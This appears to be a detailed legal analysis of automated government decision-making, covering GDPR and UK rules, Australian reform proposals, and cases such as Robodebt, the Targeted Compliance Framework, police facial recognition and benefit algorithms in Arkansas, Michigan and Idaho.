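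Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A benefits office can rarely rely on the first two, because claimants have no other office to go to. It therefore needs a law that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards, although Article 22 does not set a maximum error rate. For government, the article thus works partly as a rule about legal power, even though its purpose is to protect data subjects.

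An agency can't always avoid Article 22 by calling a system's output a recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of such decisions, and that handing over a complex algorithm doesn't count as one.

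The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22C requires safeguards for significant decisions of this kind. As Samiul Huq explains, people must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers make further rules, including about what counts as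 meaningful human involvement.

Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive information, such as health data. Without explicit consent, an organisation can base a solely automated significant decision on such data only if the decision is necessary for a contract or the law requires or authorises it, and only if there is also a substantial public interest. A department that wanted to automate decisions about disability benefits using medical records would therefore still need a law that required or authorised it to do so. These articles would not require such a law for a decision that used only wage data.

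Before February 2026, data protection law required a British department that fully automated an important decision to check whether some law authorised it. Now the department's data protection officer may be satisfied with a privacy notice and an appeal form. This makes it easier to confuse permission to process data with power to decide. But Article 22C creates no statutory power, and a rule that "an officer may cancel" still gives the power to an officer. The penalty in *Khan Properties* would have been just as invalid if the company had received every Article 22C safeguard.

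### Shared authority

Both versions of the law, and section 35a in its own way, depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Many official decisions are now made neither by a person alone nor by a machine alone, and Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest has proposed a theory for them. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), she distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic models of administrative authority by how far a system shapes the decision. She then examines authority along four dimensions: legal, epistemic (what the decision-maker knows and how), discretionary and accountability.

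Ardeleanu thinks the traditional view that officials make the final decisions is increasingly hard to defend. She accepts that an algorithm cannot hold the authority either, and concludes that officials and systems share it. Officials keep their legal competence, while algorithms increasingly shape what officials know and how they use their discretion.

The four dimensions are useful because they can vary independently. When the commissioner's officers read only a model's summary of Tomas's reply, they hold all the legal power, but the model supplies nearly all the knowledge. An audit of only the delegations, or of only the summaries' accuracy, would find nothing wrong.

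Calling the result "shared authority" is riskier. On Ardeleanu's own account, legal authority isn't shared, and it determines whether Tomas's payment has validly stopped. An agency could take the phrase to mean that its system has gained some official standing through use, or that its officers now carry only part of the responsibility. It is clearer to say that the officers have the power and the system greatly influences how they use it.

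### General policies on government AI

Most countries have no general statute on automated official decisions. They have policies or product rules that agencies must follow in addition to the law, and these focus on how well a system works.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is the oldest of the prominent policies of its kind. A department must complete a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as those for outside review and explanations, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must test for errors and unfair bias and monitor results. They must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage, which should reveal whether they lack the legal power to automate a decision. The directive cannot grant that power because it is an internal policy.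 To let immigration officials make decisions by automated system, Parliament put the permission in the immigration act.

American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office, issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements in some circumstances, but cannot waive a statute that gives the decision to somebody else. That is a good reason to consider questions of legal power separately from these requirements.

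The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and also places duties on those who use them. It classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, though it exempts some that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, and the people overseeing them must be able to disregard or reverse their output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for benefits systems. According to the act's preamble, classing a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU or national law. A system can therefore comply with the act without having the legal authority to make decisions.

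Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, in the version that took effect in December 2025, mainly covers agencies' internal organisation. It requires agencies to make named people accountable for their uses of AI, keep a register and assess the impact of more significant uses. The policy does not give an agency legal authority for a system, although an agency that complied would be well placed to discover that it lacked this authority if its assessor checked.

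| Rule or policy | Legal power to decide | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Requires another legal provision and excludes discretion | Leaves it to other rules |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | In practice requires government to have a law authorising the automated decision | Relies on safeguards and challenges by individuals |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Require a law in most government uses of sensitive data, but not otherwise | Rely on safeguards and challenges by individuals |
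| Canada's directive | Requires early legal advice but gives no power | Requires testing, monitoring and, for some systems, outside review |
| US OMB memorandum | Leaves it to other law | Requires testing and monitoring of high-impact uses |
| EU AI Act | Leaves it to other law | Requires appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems |
| Australia's AI policy | Leaves it to other law | Covers it through impact assessments |

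A single policy can reasonably leave the question of legal authority to other laws, because it can't cover what the statutes of thousands of different offices allow, while testing methods are much the same everywhere. But an agency that has spent six months on an impact assessment may mistake evidence that the system works well for proof that it is lawful.

### Australia's 2026 bill

A bill now before the Australian parliament would deal with both legal power and performance. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she told the House that it would implement two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, for a legal framework for government automation and a body to monitor it. She said the government had accepted both recommendations but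 had not implemented either.

The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, rather than give agencies new powers to automate, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site. It would prohibit unlawful automation and, with specified exceptions, prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. It resembles section 35a in requiring authority from another law and limiting the automation of discretion, although its exceptions could make it looser in practice.

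A ban on unlawful automation could be useful even though an agency that automates without authority is already acting unlawfully. At present, whether the agency had authority usually comes up only if an affected person sues, often years later and perhaps after an argument about whether there was any "decision". The bill would require a risk assessment before automation begins, create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit functions. If the Ombudsman used those functions to check for legal authority, it could find that an agency lacked authority without waiting for someone who can afford to sue.

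Agencies would also have to tell people about an automated decision that affects them and give a meaningful explanation. For high-risk systems, a person would have to be able to override the output. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an aged care funding tool whose results staff could not overrule for most of a year.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. The government had already consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 20 July 2026 ministers listed it as an AI safety priority. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* promises to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General. It gives no date, and the wording is weaker than the same list's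 promise to "legislate" a duty of care for digital services. The Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* reported that by September the department was still consulting, and that the government was working on its own bill and was unlikely to support Chaney's.

A narrower duty takes effect sooner, on 10 December 2026. Under changes to the Privacy Act, agencies and companies whose software uses people's data to make, or help make, important decisions about them will have to describe this in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this duty can apply to ordinary software, and even where a person makes the final decision. In January, the privacy regulator confirmed that at least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making and only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. But a privacy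 policy can accurately describe a system that nobody had the legal power to set up. Unless the government's framework requires agencies to identify the statute that authorises each automated decision, Australians will learn that a program decided their case before they know whether the law allowed it.

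## Robodebt: unlawful debts and inaccurate debts

Much of Australia's debate about regulating automated decisions goes back to Robodebt, a system the federal government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and said the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people.

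A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the inquiry concluded that the system did not calculate income the way the Social Security Act required and that its results were often inaccurate. The two failures usually occurred together, but a debt could be unlawful even when the amount was correct.

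### How the system raised a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the system. It worked in six steps:

1. A computer took a person's employment income for a past period, often a whole tax year, from tax office records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights in the period, which is known as income averaging.
3. It compared each averaged figure with the income the person had reported to Centrelink for that fortnight.
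4. If the averaged figures suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a set date.
5. If the person sent no evidence, or not enough, it treated the averaged figures as the person's real income.
6. It calculated a debt and sent a letter demanding payment.

The department could then deduct money from the person's current benefits, take a tax refund or use a private debt collector. The fifth step shifted the burden of proof, because the department did not have to show that it had overpaid someone and treated anyone who failed to disprove the averaged figures as owing the money. The department reviewed payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, and Justice Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

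### What the law required

The main working-age benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) sets out the rule for youth allowance before December 2020, under which income counted "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store, and his weekly payslips did not line up with his benefit fortnights. The court held that if officials knew when he received some wages but not when he earned them, they had to count the wages in the fortnight he received them.

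Under the act, a benefit payment was a debt to the government only if a provision expressly made it one. The main provision, section 1223(1), applied when someone received a payment they were not entitled to. To claim a debt, the department therefore needed a reason to think it had overpaid the person in particular fortnights. It had the power to find out by requiring employers and banks to hand over records.

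Deanna Amato, a local government worker, brought the first successful court challenge. Her lawyers also relied on the text of the act. They pointed out in *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) that several provisions let officials spread income over longer periods for specific purposes, which suggests that parliament had not allowed them to do so whenever it was convenient.

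### The averaging error in figures

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. Nadia earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
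|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | She made no claim | $175 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to $5,525. The yearly total is correct, but averaging moves half of Nadia's wages into a period when she earned none. The error can also favour the claimant. If she had earned the $2,000 while on benefits and hidden it, she would not have been entitled to any of the $600, but averaging would have produced an overpayment of only $425.

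Nadia's pattern is more likely, because people mostly claim benefits when their earnings are low. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, similarly argued in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings all year are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

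Amato received $2,882.20 in study payments as a student between April and June 2012. In March 2018 the department claimed that it had overpaid her by $2,924.28, and added a penalty of about 10 percent. The claimed overpayment was about $42 more than she had received, because the department had included a fortnight in which it paid her nothing.

She did not know about the debt. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update as a former recipient. She found out in January 2019 that the department had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. When she complained, staff carried out a "quality compliance check", removed the extra fortnight and sent a new demand for $2,754.82. The department asked her former employer and bank what she had earned only after she sued. It then decided it had overpaid her by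 $1.48.

### When averaging gave the right figure

Owen received the same benefit as Nadia all year. He earned $1,000 every fortnight but reported only $500, so he was paid $425 a fortnight when he should have been paid $175. He was overpaid $6,500 in total. Averaging his $26,000 income over the year gives the $1,000 he actually earned each fortnight, so it produces the correct debt.

The department's demand would have been invalid even if the department had held only the yearly total from the tax office. The Federal Court's orders in Amato's case, made on 27 November 2019, concerned the material that the decision-maker had. The Canberra Times' *"Irrational": government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes Justice Davies's statement that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly. The fortnightly income she had reported, which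 the department also had, was evidence against that assumption. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

The same reasoning applies to Owen. His yearly total is the same as Nadia's, so an official who sees only that total cannot tell which of them earned a steady wage. If the official demands $6,500 from Owen, the figure is right by luck. An audit that checks only outcomes would miss the breach, as it would in Ines's case.

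The declarations in *Prygodicz* treat a debt decision as invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income, or other support for that assumption. Validity therefore depends on the evidence the department had, not on how the person was actually paid. If Owen's employer had confirmed his fixed wage, the declarations would not have covered his case, and dividing his yearly income by 26 would have been a sensible way to calculate the debt.

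Because the declarations use the word "likely", the department could have had a stronger argument with better technology. If it had trained a model to predict, from a person's occupation and employer, whether they earned a steady wage, and the model was right 95 percent of the time, the department could argue that the prediction was evidence about Owen. Amato's lawyers would probably have disagreed, since they objected to any "predictive and speculative judgment" about income that the department could have checked. A reliable prediction would weaken the complaint that there was no evidence, but the department would still have to explain why it preferred the prediction to the income Owen had reported, and why it did not ask his employer.

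No judge ruled on income averaging after a contested trial. The government conceded Amato's case the week before the hearing, and it agreed to the declarations in *Prygodicz* as part of the settlement. Orders made by consent carry less weight as precedent than a reasoned judgment. But the orders in these cases rest on the ordinary rule that a finding needs some evidence, and a court would probably have reached the same result after a contested trial.

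### A real debt and an invalid demand

Under section 1223(1), a debt arises when a person receives an overpayment, without any official having to make a decision. Owen therefore owed the $6,500 before anyone noticed the overpayment, and the department's invalid demand did not cancel the debt.

Amato's lawyers challenged the demand and the debt separately, in alternative arguments. The first was that the department had no rational basis for concluding that she owed a debt. The second was that she owed no debt, so there was nothing to demand. Nadia could use both arguments, but Owen could use only the first.

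The government relied on the same distinction when it defended the class action. It accepted that averaging did not justify its demands, but claimed that it could keep money from people it had in fact overpaid, who it said included four of the five people then leading the case. It argued that the underlying debt was a "juristic reason" for keeping the money. The applicants replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The parties agreed to settle on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, so the court never decided the point.

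The settlement distinguished between averaged debts and debts based on better evidence. Some people had sent in payslips after receiving an averaged debt, and the department had recalculated what they owed. They received compensation only if the department had taken more than the recalculated amount. Others had sent payslips in reply to the first letter and never had an averaged debt. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful system had tainted these debts too, because it had prompted people to supply the evidence against them. Justice Murphy thought this argument would probably fail. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members received nothing because their debts were based on such records.

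That is sound in principle, since a correct calculation from a genuine payslip has a lawful basis whatever prompted the person to send it. In 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had collected on averaged debts. The result is still uncomfortable, because Owen would have got his money back by ignoring the first letter but not by answering it honestly.

### How the question of power disappeared

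Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the system existed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014 Human Services raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. That department's lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the act, because it required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Its policy staff agreed, and added that an averaged debt might be the wrong amount.

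In February 2015 a briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should work on the plan and the necessary changes to the law. By 3 March a draft budget proposal stated that no legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

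Nobody had answered the lawyers' objection to averaging. The officials who wrote the proposal had left averaging out of it, so a minister who read it had no reason to ask whether the method was lawful.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. Each decision settled only one person's case, so merits review helped the people who used it but did not stop the department from averaging everyone else's income. If the department thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to obtain a court ruling that applied generally, but it did not. Justice Murphy said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

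Court challenges could also end without a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, challenged a debt of about $4,000, the department cancelled it and then argued that continuing the case was pointless. It also cancelled Amato's debt but let that case continue.

By the end of 2016 the system was attracting heavy public criticism over its legality, its inaccuracy and the way it treated people. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix the problems recipients had experienced, and hired the consulting firm PwC to help with operational issues. It replaced the program with a similar one in 2017 and another in late 2018, both of which still used averaging. Clearer letters and a better website could have reduced the number of wrong debts, because more people would have sent payslips, but the department would still have had no lawful basis for its demands to people who did not reply.

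The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme's legality in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that officials gave him a document combining the 2014 advice with new advice. The Commission considered the new advice incorrect and found that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced its content. Officials also falsely claimed that the departments had changed the plan since 2014 in response to the original concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. He also accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time, which was often only a yearly income total.

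Averaging continued for more than two years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the process did not comply with the act. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### Repayments and settlements

The department recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people, or nearly $2,000 each on average. The government later refunded this money and cancelled the averaged debts that people had not paid. Under the 2021 settlement it also paid $112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. Some people who objected to the settlement described severe anxiety and thoughts of suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt that she says he did not owe.

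In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the system was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied for more time to appeal against the settlement so that the class could claim misfeasance in public office.

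An official who exceeds a power commits misfeasance only if they knew the act was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. The new documents therefore mattered even though the government had already admitted that the debts had no legal basis.

The government settled again in 2025, and Justice Beach approved the terms on 23 June 2026. On top of the earlier $112 million, the government will pay up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administering the payments, and $13.5 million for legal costs. People who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss, and some others can take $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may include up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness.

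The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. A 2026 act facilitates the payments. On current estimates, the fixed payments will be complete by February 2027 and the individual payments by the end of July 2028.

### Dishonesty or automation?

Robodebt is often cited as a warning about automation, and there is also good evidence for seeing it mainly as a failure of honesty and oversight. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission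 cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Just over half of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) come from its chapters on budget proposals, government lawyers, the tribunal and the Ombudsman. Only two are specifically about automated decision-making, and Kate Chaney's 2026 bill addresses them.

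The calculation was also simple enough for a clerk to do on paper. The debt would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had divided the yearly income by 26 by hand. Human review did not solve the problem either. The staff who rechecked Amato's debt found the extra fortnight but left the averaging in place, because they were checking whether the department had applied its method correctly, not whether the law allowed that method.

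The unlawful plan got through cabinet and survived an investigation because of dishonesty, but automation helps to explain how it reached 433,000 people. Automation let the department send demands to hundreds of thousands of people without assigning anyone to contact their employers, and it turned a failure to reply into a debt. If officers had needed to satisfy themselves that each debt was owed, they would have raised far fewer debts, and some might have objected to the method. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff properly when designing new programs.

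The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process. These changes should make it much harder to hide a legal problem like Robodebt's from ministers. They are less likely to reveal such a problem in a system that an agency builds or alters within its existing budget, because the agency may not need to submit a proposal.

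Honesty about the 2014 advice would not have been enough to protect Nadia either. If ministers had read it, they could have asked parliament to authorise averaging. Parliament might have refused, but if it had agreed, the department could lawfully have demanded $5,525 from her for a period in which she earned nothing.

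## Court cases and inquiries on other government systems

Robodebt's averaging never had a legal basis. A later Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, appears to have had a legal basis for its cancellations until parliament changed one word of the legislation. Courts and investigators elsewhere have examined other systems that lacked proper authority, and others that produced bad decisions under a power the agency did have. The two problems often occur together, so it is easier to sort the cases by their main failure than to separate them completely.

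### Missing or inadequate authority

Australians on unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the framework has penalised people who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason. Someone who reaches its last stage loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the government cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

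Until April 2022, the act provided that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so an officer also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

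The software stayed the same after the act changed. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officers still decided only whether the person had an excuse. If an officer recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment immediately, and nobody decided whether to cancel it, as the act now required. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. Section 6A, the deeming provision for social security decisions, doesn't make them lawful, because the program didn't make that decision either.

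The employment department told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment "to better reflect existing practice", so it had planned no changes to the system. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the automation worked. Quality checks at the department and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, also missed the error. A check on whether officers had judged people's excuses correctly would have found nothing wrong, because the unlawful step came afterwards.

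The department paused these cancellations in July 2024, after 985 cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but only about 16 percent of people using the employment service. By December 2025, 604 people had received $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because anyone who wanted more had to find old records to prove the cost of the department's own error.

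The number of unlawful cancellations may be much larger. The Ombudsman also noted concerns about a separate power to cancel payments when someone doesn't reconnect with the employment service within four weeks, and cited a Guardian analysis alleging more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says in *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework* that it resumed using that power on 26 October 2026. The type of cancellation the Ombudsman found unlawful remains on hold. In August, the department's Secretary, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, including human involvement in key parts of the process. He expected this to happen in early 2027.

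An agency can also have a general power to use a technology but too few rules about how to use it. South Wales Police deployed live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, alerted an officer to any match and automatically deleted the other images. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice. He argued that scanning his face breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". He did not complain that the software had mistaken him for someone on a watchlist.

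The Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The judges held that neither legislation nor the police force's own policies gave clear guidance on where it could use the cameras or whom it could put on a watchlist, which left officers too much discretion. They also held that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had failed to investigate whether the software was biased. But they found no clear evidence of bias, and they considered the scanning proportionate because its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor.

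A 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police in London is a useful comparison. In February 2024 the force's software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The force rewrote its policy that September, and the claimants added a challenge to the new version in November. In December the force agreed to pay Thompson to settle his claim about the stop, but the challenge to the policy went ahead.

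In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the claimants accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition cameras, but argued that the policy left too much to individual officers. The court ruled against them and stressed that it was not judging the merits of facial recognition.

The new policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The High Court's official summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), explains that these rules together prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how effective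 the cameras were, because those questions did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful.

Bridges won his case even though the software never matched him with anyone, while Thompson, whom it misidentified, lost his challenge to the policy. Accuracy could still matter in such cases. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants' narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty, and the error rate could be relevant to both arguments. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026).

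Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people at home. In Arkansas, nurses assessed how many hours of care each person needed until the state's Department of Human Services replaced their assessments with an algorithm. A group of people with severe disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) reports that the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour because of the way the state had adopted the algorithm.

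They eventually won on the issue of public notice, which was unrelated to how much care they needed. State law requires an agency to notify the public before it adopts a rule of this kind. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found the department's notice inadequate and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

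The department asked legislators that week to approve an emergency rule. An official told them the normal procedure would take 90 to 100 days, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). The programme had more than 8,000 beneficiaries and was processing about 1,300 applications a month. Legislators approved the rule, but a court blocked it too. The department then adopted a new rule by the correct procedure, and the judge lifted the ban. The Supreme Court later dismissed the department's appeal because there was nothing left to decide, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

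The Verge reported in 2018 that the algorithm also had an error in how it handled cerebral palsy, which had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. Correcting the error would not have lifted the ban. Proper public notice would have met the judge's objection without giving anyone more hours, though it might have led someone to spot the error earlier.

### Bad judgments under an existing power

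Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had the power to penalise fraud. The state's Supreme Court accepted that a statute authorised the agency to decide whether someone had committed fraud and had to repay benefits, according to Justia's *Michigan Unemployment Ins. Agy. v. Lucente*. But between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), make many of these decisions.

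In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. They alleged that it spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did over a year, and inferred fraud if the worker had reported no income for any week in that period. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages or tax refunds.

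The best-known figure for the system's errors, 93 percent, comes from a state review of 22,427 of 53,633 fraud cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases it reviewed. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 other cases and reversed a smaller share, 47.5 percent, of those it examined in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

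The final review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people, and led to $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the accusations. If that were true of all the cases, the agency would have reversed about 80 percent of those outside the first review, which seems inconsistent with its own figure of 47.5 percent. The 85 percent probably covers only the cases that the software decided without staff. Even at 47.5 percent, the agency withdrew nearly half the accusations it reviewed.

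The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the reforms it had made (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Another group of claimants sued for compensation in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that the agency had taken their property without due process, the fair procedure the constitution guarantees. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

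The dispute in Idaho was also about how the state made a decision, not whether it had the authority to make it. Idaho uses a formula to set annual budgets for the home care of adults with developmental disabilities. In July 2011 it changed the weights in the formula, and many people's budgets fell. Its letters to them gave the new amount but not the reason for the cut, according to a case summary by midpage, a legal research service. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, which began *K.W. v. Armstrong*, alleged cuts of up to 42 percent and objected that the state was keeping its method secret. K.W., the first plaintiff, was a 30-year-old with an assessed functional age of 15 months.

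The state argued that lowering someone's budget did not deprive them of property, so the constitutional right to a fair procedure did not apply. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected its defence of the letters three times. In 2014 he wrote that a revised letter "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* reports that his order restored more than $16 million in assistance. A federal appeals court upheld his decision to extend the protection to the whole class, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

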